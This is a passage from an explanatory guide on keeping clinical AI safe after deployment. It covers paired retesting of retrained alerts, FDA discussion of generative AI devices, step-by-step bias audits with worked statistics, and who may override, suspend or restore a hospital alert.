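Some of the 30 patients whom only the old version caught probably scored just above the threshold before retraining and just below it afterwards, which is normal. But some of the new misses may share a cause. Suppose 40 of the 500 patients were on dialysis, and the old version caught 32 of them. If the new version misses 20 of those 32, as well as the eight that the old version missed, sensitivity for dialysis patients has fallen from 80% to 30%, even though overall sensitivity has risen.

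New misses can also be more dangerous than old ones because staff have adapted to the old version. Nurses on the dialysis ward may have learned to expect an alert when a patient gets worse. Doctors can review 30 records in a few days, and the hospital should delay the release if they find a pattern like this.

The choice of records can also distort the comparison. In the previous section's example, the live records contained only 200 of the 400 patients whom the old version would catch in a silent run, but all 100 of those it missed. If treatment worked equally well whether or not the new version would have flagged the patient, the old version would appear to catch 200 of 300 patients and the new one 220. The gain would appear to be nearly 7 percentage points, when it is really 1. The versions would disagree on only 50 patients, down from 65, with the new version catching 35 and the old one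 15. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The hospital can avoid this error by using records from its original silent run, provided that its patients and equipment have not changed much since.

### Releasing a new version, and going back

Version pinning means a product keeps using one named version of a model until someone deliberately switches it to another. This gives the developer and the hospital time to test the next version. However, pinning doesn't protect against drift. A supplier may also eventually withdraw the old version, so the contract should specify how long it will remain available.

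After the paired test, the hospital can release the new version in stages, first running it silently, then using it on a few wards and finally everywhere. The early stages mainly catch gross faults, such as missing inputs or far too many alerts. If the first wards have only 50 deteriorating patients a month, a control limit three standard errors below 80% is 63%. Smaller losses could easily go unnoticed, so the paired test has to come first.

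The hospital should also be able to return to the earlier version quickly. It needs to keep that version ready to run, with its threshold and data connections, and decide in advance who can order the return and what results would justify it. Going back isn't always safe. If the developer retrained the model because the laboratory had bought a new analyser, the old version would misread the new analyser's results. In that case, staff should score patients by hand instead.

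### Why generative models are harder to retest

Regulators have little experience of medical devices that use generative models, which produce text, images or other content. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any such device, and MedTech Dive also reports that none are on the market. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, may be an exception. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a blog post by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes it as a conversational language model around a fixed protocol.

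In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather views before it makes any policy. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper notes that these products can change through their prompts (the instructions a model receives), retrieval methods and guardrails, as well as through the model itself. The FDA therefore wants developers to test the finished device rather than rely on good results for the underlying model alone.

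Under the paper's approach, developers would start with standard tests of safety, clinical skill and performance across different conditions, then confirm the results with real or realistic clinical cases, for instance by running the device silently in a hospital. Another law firm, WSGR, says developers might repeat the standard tests on a schedule and after any change to the underlying model.

A generative model can answer the same question differently each time, which makes it harder to compare versions. Suppose a model gives correct advice 95% of the time on each of 500 cases. If the developer runs the same version twice, about 24 cases will go from right to wrong and about 24 from wrong to right. Thirty new errors in an updated version would therefore be little evidence that the update made the model worse. The developer has to run each version several times on every case and measure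 how often the old version's answers to the same case differ. The FDA's paper lists repeated runs and reworded questions as possible tests.

**Grading advice takes many hours.** Staff can check whether an alert appeared, but a clinician has to read a paragraph of advice to judge whether it is safe. If the developer runs two versions of the system five times on each of 500 cases, it has 5,000 answers to grade. Two clinicians who each spend five minutes on every answer would need more than 800 hours in total. Clinicians may also disagree about what a good answer is. One option in the FDA's paper is to use the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians as the standard.

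**Automated graders.** A second language model can grade the answers far more cheaply, but developers have to validate it too. Innolitics suggests that clinicians grade 1,000 reports and a model trained on their judgements grade the rest. It earlier proposed accepting a grader only if human auditors agreed with more than 95% of its decisions. Like the hospital alert's overall accuracy, that figure can mislead when dangerous errors are rare, so developers should also measure what share of the dangerous answers the grader catches.

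The grader and the product may also share blind spots, especially if they use related models. The FDA's paper says that graders should be independent of both the device's developer and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model. Pennic (2026) reports in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* that the agency is also funding research on this. Cognita will use a panel of language models to grade radiology reports from about a million examinations, and send serious disagreements to radiologists. The panel will not disagree about errors that every model misses, so radiologists should also read a random sample of the reports on which the panel agrees. Developers also need to pin the grader's version, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the product.

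A general-purpose model may have seen public test questions during training, so a higher score after an update may reflect memorisation rather than skill. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret.

### Unannounced updates, and who should catch them

The FDA is considering controls for changes to generative products, from a record in the developer's own files to authorisation before release. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also wants to know how contracts and technical controls could help developers detect and respond to updates by model suppliers. Innolitics recommends negotiating version pinning and advance notice. It has also proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch changes the supplier did not announce, but this works only if the developer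 knows how much the results normally vary from night to night.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that current quality rules require developers to retest after a design change, but a generative product may change continuously, with no distinct event to trigger a test. The FDA's paper also does not explain how developers should set pass marks for such products. This omission is serious because, without a pass mark, a developer can repeat a test after every update and never have to withdraw the update.

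The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, instead of general "competency". This would also make retesting easier, because a developer can count successes and failures on a defined task and compare two versions case by case.

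A more contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, supports the idea because a study before sale covers only one version of a product that will keep changing. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them. Monitoring can be slow to detect small losses in performance even for a simple alert, and is likely to be slower if clinicians have to grade every answer. The trade is therefore easier to defend for products whose mistakes would do little harm or whose answers a clinician can check before acting.

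Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is reasonable for changes to the model, which a hospital may be unable to see. But the developer cannot see when a hospital changes its laboratory equipment or starts using the product for a new purpose. A purchase contract can require the developer to give notice of updates and share the paired test results, and require the hospital to report changes in its equipment and in how it uses the product.

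## How is a system audited for unintended bias?

A system can stay within its overall limits while failing one kind of patient, such as the dialysis patients in the previous section. On its own, the fall in their sensitivity from 80% to 30% would lower the fictional hospital's overall figure only to 76%, still above the control chart's limit of 74.6%. A bias audit looks for gaps like this one, in seven steps:

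1. Choose the harms and the groups.
2. Obtain data on who belongs to each group.
3. Check what the developer trained the model to predict.
4. Compare errors between groups.
5. Look for the causes of any gap.
6. Decide what to do about it.
7. Record the results and set the date of the next audit.

### Choosing the harms and the groups

The auditor first writes down which error does the most harm, because this determines which measure matters later. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, consider three hospital uses. For a sepsis warning, they give priority to avoiding missed cases, because each hour of delay lowers the chance of survival. They do the same for a score that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days, because a missed patient goes home without extra support. For a score that predicts death in hospital, a false alarm is also a danger, because it may lead doctors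 to raise end-of-life care with a family too early.

An auditor can start with the characteristics covered by discrimination law, such as age, sex, ethnicity and disability, and use medical knowledge to add others. The hospital alert relies on heart rate, so the auditor should compare patients who take beta-blockers with those who don't, although no law protects them as a group. Roy and colleagues also include insurance, income and housing, which affect how much care patients have had and therefore how much a model can learn from their records.

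Broad categories can hide differences in performance between the smaller groups within them. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) cites research suggesting that the usual coarse race categories may understate these differences. But each extra group tested adds a chance of a false finding, so the auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results and correct for the number of comparisons.

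### Obtaining group data

Hospitals nearly always know a patient's age and sex, but their records of ethnicity are less complete. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* describes a data set of 20,413 patients in which 2,237 had no known ethnicity, more than the largest minority group (1,584 Black patients). The auditor should report patients of unknown ethnicity as a separate group, because they may include people who arrived too ill to answer questions.

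Some organisations guess a missing ethnicity from a person's name or postcode, and wrong guesses can make the difference in performance between groups look smaller than it is. If true sensitivity is 70% in one group and 80% elsewhere, and a fifth of the people assigned to the first group don't belong to it, that group's measured sensitivity is 72%. The gap then looks like 8 points instead of 10, and the auditor needs about 50% more patients to confirm it.

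In the European Union, ethnic origin and health are among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may use only on specific legal grounds. Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has given hospitals and other deploying organisations such a ground for detecting and correcting bias that is likely to affect health and safety. The European Union attached strict conditions. The organisation must

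- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- pseudonymise the records, secure them and document who has access
- keep them from other parties
- delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
- record why it needed them.

Two of these conditions make an audit harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents hospitals from pooling their patients' records or giving them to an outside auditor. They could exchange counts instead, such as "210 of 300 flagged", if the groups are large enough to hide individuals. The duty to delete means a hospital should keep its tables of counts so that it can compare them with next year's results.

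The European Commission had proposed a looser test than strict necessity, but lawmakers restored the strict one, Cooley reports. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to the whole approach. It wanted stronger duties on developers and users of AI, and warned that making sensitive data easier to use is especially dangerous for groups who already face discrimination.

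EDF has a point, because the final law permits bias checks without requiring them, so people may bear the privacy risk without getting the benefit. However, EDF also wants organisations to identify and correct bias, which they can't do without knowing who belongs to which group. Requiring audits and keeping the present safeguards would address both concerns better than withholding the data.

### Checking the target

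A model can predict its target accurately for everyone and still be biased if the target is a poor stand-in for what matters. A well-known case is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the program's scores and inputs, along with the patients' later health records, and compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the article in a university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

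Black patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. The program did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did this about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The program therefore scored them as healthier than equally sick White patients. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

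The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. The new target cut the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The data come from 2013 to 2015, so they don't describe the products on sale today.

Any auditor can still use the researchers' method of taking patients with the same score and comparing the groups on a measure of illness that was not part of the training target. For example, if the hospital alert was trained to predict transfers to intensive care, the auditor could compare blood results. Doctors may transfer one group later than another, and the model would then have learned that the first group is at lower risk.

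Unequal testing has a similar effect, because differences in how often groups are tested can carry over into models trained on the results. For this reason, *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) examined how often intensive care patients with sepsis had their lactate measured. But wrong labels do not always damage a model. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group as negative before training. Accuracy for that group mostly held up because the model could learn the correct pattern from everyone else.

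Those researchers could see this because they tested the models on correct labels. A hospital's test records usually contain the same errors as the training data, so clinicians should review a sample of cases from each group.

### Four measures that cannot all be equal

Auditors mostly use four definitions of equal performance:

| Measure | What must be the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity | The share of deteriorating patients whom the system flags |
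| Equal false alarm rates | The share of stable patients whom the system flags |
| Equal predictive value | The share of alerts that are correct |
| Calibration within groups | How often patients with a given stated risk deteriorate |

A system generally can't satisfy all four when the event is more common in one group. Suppose the hospital alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups of 10,000 patients:

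| | 5% deteriorate | 10% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts | 400 | 800 |
| False alarms | 950 | 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 47% |

The system makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but an alert is much more likely to be right in the second. This follows from a formula:

odds that an alert is correct = (sensitivity / false alarm rate) × odds of deteriorating

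The first factor is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 in both groups. The odds of deteriorating are 1 to 19 in the lower-risk group and 1 to 9 in the other, so the results must differ. To reach 47% in the lower-risk group without losing sensitivity, the hospital would have to cut its false alarms there from 950 to 450, which would make the two groups' false alarm rates unequal.

This conflict became public in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, and its developer replied that the scores were calibrated. Loftus and others explain in a 2018 paper that both claims could be true. Mathematicians have proved that equal error rates and calibration are compatible only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with the same underlying rate.

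A model's performance can differ between groups because the condition it predicts is more common in some of them, and an auditor who doesn't know this may mistake the difference for a fault in the model. When Wong and colleagues audited the second version of the Epic sepsis model, they found that its performance in each group closely followed how common sepsis was there, with no major departure from that pattern by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

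### Which measure suits a safety decision

People disagree about these measures partly because they need different things from the system. A patient who is getting worse wants to know the chance that the system will detect the decline, which is its sensitivity. A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right, and would like that likelihood to be the same for every patient. A manager with too few nurses may care most about false alarms.

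For an urgent alert, sensitivity should come first, because a missed patient may die, whereas a false alarm leads only to a short visit to the bedside. Roy and colleagues reach the same conclusion for sepsis warnings. They compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because a system could otherwise catch every case by raising alerts constantly. The requirement works better as a minimum, such as at least 75% sensitivity in every group, than as strict equality. A hospital could achieve equality by making the alert worse for the group it serves best, without helping any other group.

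Calibration matters more when staff act on the stated probability, as a doctor does when weighing a risky treatment. The auditor should still report all four measures, so that readers who would have chosen a different measure can check that result.

Sensitivity calculated from live records can mislead, because a correct alert may lead to treatment that prevents the event it predicted, and the records then don't count it as correct. Suppose true sensitivity is 80% in two groups. If prompt treatment saves half of the flagged patients in one group and a quarter in the other, the records show sensitivities of 67% and 75%, so the alert appears to work better for the group that gets worse care. Records from a silent run, in which staff don't see the alerts, avoid this problem.

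### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose one group makes up 5% of the hospital's patients, so about 25 of its members deteriorate each month. On a monthly control chart for this group, the standard error is 8 percentage points and the lower three-standard-error limit is 56%. If sensitivity in the group fell from 80% to 70%, the chart would raise an alarm in only about one month in twenty.

An audit does better by collecting cases for longer and comparing the group with everyone else. To have an 80% chance of confirming a gap between 70% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level, against a comparison group 19 times larger, the hospital needs

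(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 19) / 0.1² ≈ 170

deteriorating patients from the smaller group, which takes seven months. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The larger group contributes only the small term divided by 19, so adding more of its patients would hardly help. The size of the gap matters far more:

| True sensitivity in the smaller group | Deteriorating patients needed | Time |
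|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 2 months |
| 70% | 170 | 7 months |
| 75% | 615 | 25 months |

A recent evaluation at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had far too few cases to establish whether an alert worked equally well for Black and White patients. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran the alert silently for 90 days in intensive care, where it detected 73% of 99 emergencies in advance. Sensitivity was 83% for White patients and 57% for Black patients. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), but that is little evidence of equal performance, because only 15 of the patients who had an emergency were Black. Some patients had several emergencies, which are not independent, so the study provided less information than 99 independent cases would have.

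*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a group "unresolved". In its simulations, a test detected a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members, and in about 95% when it had 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that a group of only a few people may never provide conclusive evidence, however large the gap. For example, if the hospital has five deteriorating patients from a group and the alert's true sensitivity is 80%, the alert would miss at least three of the five about 6% of the time by chance.

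Pooling data gives an auditor more cases but can make the results misleading. Combining several years works only if the system stayed the same throughout. Combining several hospitals can hide a problem with one hospital's equipment. Merging similar groups can entirely hide a gap between them, such as when the alert catches 60% of cases in one group and 90% in another. A hierarchical model partly pools the groups by moving each group's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the group is small. This produces fewer false findings, but it also makes real gaps in the smallest groups look smaller.

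**Intersecting groups** make the shortage worse. Suppose sensitivity is 90% for younger women and older men but 70% for older women and younger men, and the four groups are the same size. Separate audits by sex and by age would each show 80% for every group. Only a table that combines sex and age shows the gap. But two sexes, four age bands and six ethnic groups make 48 combinations, with about ten deteriorating patients a month in each on average and far fewer in the smallest. The auditor should therefore choose in advance a few combinations where there is a medical reason to expect a problem.

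If someone suspects that a system harms a group too small to test, the auditor can study how the system works. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining the inputs, the decision procedure and how group membership could affect the result. For example, data from five patients on a rare drug can't prove that an alert misses people who take it, but a pharmacist can explain that the drug suppresses the fever the alert relies on.

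### Looking for the cause

An auditor first checks whether the model ranks one group's patients less well or gives that group higher or lower scores overall. AUC separates the two because it measures ranking without a threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals that had recorded race. No model showed a significant race difference in AUC at either hospital. With the same threshold for all race groups, however, false alarm rates differed significantly between groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

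Some groups were small, so a modest difference in ranking remains possible. But the pattern also held when the researchers trained a model's image-processing part on racially balanced data, so more balanced data would probably not have closed these gaps.

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip, and many deterioration alerts use its readings. Melanin, the pigment in skin, affects these readings, making them less accurate for some people. The teaching case *The Silent Saboteur* cites the best-known earlier study, which found dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. That study, like much of the older research, used race as a stand-in for skin tone.

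Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly with a handheld instrument. They tested five oximeters on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units and compared each reading with a blood sample. England's health service had supplied these oximeters for home use during the pandemic. At the same true blood oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

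Even a difference this small can matter, because staff and patients act on thresholds. The home scheme told people to seek help at a reading of 94% or less. Among patients whose true value was 92% or lower, the share with a reading above 94% ranged from 1% to 27% for light skin and from 8% to 62% for dark skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common on dark skin, as one would expect if readings are too high. The patients were critically ill, so the figures may differ for people at home, and the study did not test hospital-grade devices.

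An alert that uses these readings inherits their error, and retraining may not remove it, because the model never receives the true value. The manufacturers' usual test would not have revealed the problem either. Martin and colleagues report that the current international standard requires testing on only ten people, sets no requirement on skin tone, and uses a measure of average error that hardly changes with skin tone. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance would require at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, but it would still accept a difference of 1.5 points, about the largest that Martin and colleagues found.

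A training sample can be large enough overall and still contain almost nobody from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example in which a standard formula recommends 511 patients for a kidney-injury model. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White patients but only 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model's accuracy varied with the make-up of its training data and was lower for younger and older patients, who were the least represented. On one data set in which 65.6% of the patients were men, its AUC was 0.85 for men and 0.80 for women. This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model performed worse for some groups because its training data included fewer of them.

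*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. In 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set, the miss rate differed significantly between children and adults, and the average difference was about 20%. Miss rates were similar on average for men and women, and for people with lighter and darker skin, although *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites other work that found more misses for people with darker skin. The 2023 study tested research detectors, so its figures don't show how cars on the road perform today.

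A pedestrian detector may miss children more often than adults because its training images contain few children, or because children take up fewer pixels. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* therefore checks whether gaps between groups persist among pedestrians of similar height in the image. If the gap between children and adults disappears at similar heights, a sharper camera may help more than extra pictures of children.

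Automated tools for finding causes can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues tested one on synthetic data, where they knew the true cause. It found that cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they pointed it at the wrong input columns, it found the cause in none of 48 cases and gave no sign of a problem.

### Remedies

The best remedy removes the cause, as the new target did for the cost-based program. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) traces the bias in oximeters to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths, and proposes sources that emit only one. A pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, found almost no difference by skin tone with a prototype of this kind. The FDA has not yet approved the prototype. Extra training data has had a smaller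 effect. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), first training a model on synthetic X-rays reduced the gap in underdiagnosis between groups defined by sex and ethnicity from 26 to 21 points.

A hospital can change an alert threshold in a day, but it can rarely replace its sensors or retrain a supplier's model within weeks. Suppose the alert catches 70% of deteriorating patients in the 5% group, with a false alarm rate of 10%. If a lower threshold for that group raised these rates to 80% and 15%, the hospital would flag 30 more of the group's 300 deteriorating patients each year, with 285 more false alarms. Nurses would make about ten extra bedside checks for each additional patient found, which most hospitals would probably accept.

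In Roy and colleagues' simulations, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating each group's probabilities made them more accurate but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs. An auditor should therefore not expect recalibration to equalise error rates.

The main objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people with the same risk differently. A patient with a stated risk of 12% would get a visit, while someone from another group with a stated risk of 14% would not. This objection holds only if the scores are calibrated within each group. Otherwise, the first patient's true risk may be 18%, for instance because an oximeter reads too high. The auditor should therefore check calibration by group before anyone changes a threshold.

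If the scores are calibrated but sensitivity is lower in one group, deteriorating patients in that group probably show weaker warning signs. It is then usually fairer to lower the threshold for everyone, or to have nurses also score that group by hand.

Setting thresholds by a protected attribute also raises a legal objection. Loftus and others note that the law sometimes prohibits treating similar people differently because of such an attribute, and American hospitals that receive federal funds must already look for decision tools that use race. A hospital can often avoid the problem by basing the threshold on the cause of the disparity. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study that reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views, without using anyone's race. Thresholds for different oximeter models or scanner types would work similarly.

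Whichever remedy the hospital chooses, it has to test the result on its own patients. Lotfinia and colleagues also cite research in which models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data.

### The record and the next audit

The record should let a stranger repeat the audit. It names the version of the system, the groups and the reasons for choosing them, the source of the group data and how much was missing. It also gives the number of cases behind each figure, the uncertainty, and the smallest gap that the audit could have detected. After a year, the fictional hospital's main table might look like this:

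| Group | Deteriorating patients | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of patients | 1,200 | 80% (78–82%) | No large gap | None |
| 5% of patients | 300 | 70% (65–75%) | Gap confirmed | Nurses also score by hand while staff look for the cause |
| 1% of patients | 60 | 75% (64–86%) | Unresolved | Pool with other hospitals' counts, study the inputs |

The smallest group's sensitivity could be anywhere from 64% to 86%, so readers need the intervals to avoid assuming that this group was doing better than the middle one.

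The number of cases also determines how often an audit is worth doing. The 5% group has 25 deteriorating patients a month, or 300 a year, which gives a yearly audit an 80% chance of confirming a gap of seven or eight points. A quarterly audit of 75 patients would reliably find only gaps of about 15 points or more. A yearly audit is therefore a sensible default for this hospital, and New York City's law on hiring software sets the same interval.

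Between audits, the hospital can keep a running total of misses for the groups of most concern. It should set the alarm limit from its own data, because Roy and colleagues found that a limit tuned on one simulated population did not transfer to another.

The hospital should audit the system earlier than planned after changes such as a new version, a new type of sensor or a shift in who comes to the hospital. For a new version, it doesn't need to spend another year collecting cases, because it can run both versions on the stored records of the same 300 patients.

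## What should an override procedure contain, and what should be recorded?

A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong has to act within minutes and can't wait for a bias audit, which can take months to confirm a fault, so she needs to know beforehand what she is allowed to do. Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, a non-profit organisation that collects reports of problems with medical devices. At a conference in November 2026, he asked, "Who has the authority?" Health Data Management's account of his remarks, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), separates three powers that a hospital has to assign: overriding one output, suspending the system across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to use again. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to build in the means to override and stop a system, but each hospital still has to decide who may use them.

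### A collision after contradictory instructions

Late on 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision threatens, tells them to climb or descend. TCAS contains no learned model, but the accident shows what can happen when a person and a machine give opposite instructions and the rules don't make clear which to follow.

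The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), found that the air traffic controller noticed the danger too late and told the passenger jet's crew to descend. TCAS then instructed them to climb and the cargo jet's crew to descend. The cargo jet's crew followed TCAS, while the passenger jet's crew kept following the controller. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after TCAS first instructed the cargo jet's crew to descend.

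The systemic causes BFU listed included rules and procedures for TCAS that were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". It also found that the air navigation company had for years tolerated night shifts in which one controller worked while the other rested.

Pilots with half a minute left can't settle whether a controller or a machine has priority. Everyone also needs to follow the same rule, because the cargo crew's response was safe only if the other crew obeyed TCAS too. For disagreements about an alert, a hospital could adopt the rule that anyone may call for urgent help and nobody may cancel that call without seeing the patient.

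### Who holds each power

In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. If the errors form a pattern, the clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions, informs the digital health team and reports the problem to the supplier. In air traffic control, controllers accept or reject recommendations for their own sectors, while supervisors decide whether to switch a system on or off.

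For the fictional hospital alert, the procedure could look like this:

| | Override | Suspension | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The nurse or doctor treating the patient | The senior nurse on duty for one ward, the medical director or a named deputy for the group | The medical director, after advice from someone outside the project |
| Grounds | Own clinical judgement | A written limit crossed, or a credible sign of danger | Cause found, repair tested |
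| Speed | At once, without permission | Within 15 minutes, day or night | No deadline |
| What replaces the system | A bedside check | Scoring by hand | Scoring by hand continues alongside it at first |
| Who is told | Colleagues caring for the patient | All affected wards, technical staff, the developer, and the authorities where the law requires it | Everyone who was told of the suspension |

Every decision-maker should be able to override the alert, because an override affects one patient and staff can easily reverse it. Fewer people should be able to suspend the alert, because suspension also removes it for patients for whom it works, but one of them must always be reachable. The senior nurse can suspend the alert on her own ward while staff try to reach the medical director.

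The procedure should name one person on duty for each decision. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring software, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends identifying who is accountable for final safety decisions and reassigning the role when that person changes jobs. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some American health systems now design the "kill switch" before they launch a tool.

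An override procedure should also allow partial suspension, because people hesitate to use a power that is too drastic. Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a self-driving car company's permit. In August 2023, Cruise's driverless taxis blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV negotiated a voluntary agreement to halve the fleet instead of taking all the cars off the road. It can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a driver in the car. The hospital could likewise suspend its alert for dialysis patients only.

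### Working without the system

Switching a system off is safe only if something else takes over in time. In October 2021, a test vehicle belonging to the self-driving car developer Pony.AI hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The system shut down because a rounding error had made a diagnostic check report a false fault.

Hospitals have more time but need more staff. Suppose the fictional group's 10,000 monthly patients stay for four days on average, so that about 1,330 are in hospital at once. If nurses score each patient by hand three times a day, and each score adds two minutes to their normal observations, the group needs about 133 extra hours of nursing a day, or 17 eight-hour shifts. The suspension plan has to specify how the group will find those hours, for instance by postponing planned operations or calling in reserve staff.

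A fallback can be limited to essential functions. Gaube and colleagues report that many air traffic control organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land all aircraft safely as soon as possible. A hospital can also temporarily do less than usual, for example by scoring only the patients at highest risk every four hours.

A procedure that works for one failure may fail when many happen together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. The remote staff who answer must know the vehicle's situation and be able to immobilise it.

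Drills can expose such weaknesses before an emergency. The hospital could switch off the alert on one ward without warning the nurses, while a second team watches the scores and steps in if a patient is in danger. It would measure how long the nurses take to notice and to complete the first manual scores, and check whether the person who can order a wider suspension answers the phone at 3 a.m. Nurses on each ward should also score patients by hand for one shift a month so that new staff learn how.

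### Returning to service

Restarting is the least urgent of the three decisions, but managers may want to rush it because manual work is expensive. The person who decides should therefore hear from someone outside the project and require both a written explanation of the cause and evidence that the repair worked. In California, a company that wants the DMV to lift a restriction must similarly submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. In air traffic control, system changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

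A short trial run is weak evidence on its own, because three days of silent running can reveal a missing data feed but not a moderate fall in sensitivity. If staff never found the cause of the problem, they should keep scoring by hand for several weeks after the restart. Staff also need to enter into the system the readings they recorded on paper during the suspension, because the model may otherwise treat the gap as a sign that nobody was worried about the patient.

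### Protecting people who intervene

Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness to act among the preconditions for intervention. A nurse who expects to be blamed for wrongly overruling the system, but not for wrongly following it, will tend to follow it. The hospital should judge either choice by what she knew at the time. It should protect staff who make honest mistakes either way, but not those who act recklessly or falsify records. This protection should also cover a senior nurse who suspends the alert and later learns that it was working properly.

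Even if a hospital promises not to discipline its staff, patients can still sue. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal "safe harbors" to encourage organisations to report and share safety events involving AI. Such protection would help most with near misses, which are easy to keep quiet about because they cause no injury. Duke Health, an American hospital group, has made reporting easier by adding an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. The flag brings in a clinical reviewer and a monitor from its AI governance team, so a nurse filing a report doesn't have to work out which software was at fault.

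### The intervention record

An intervention record should let someone who was not there reconstruct what the decision-maker saw and did.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Time of the output and of the response | Shows the order of events and whether there was time to check |
| System version and alert threshold | Links the case to the validation results for that version |
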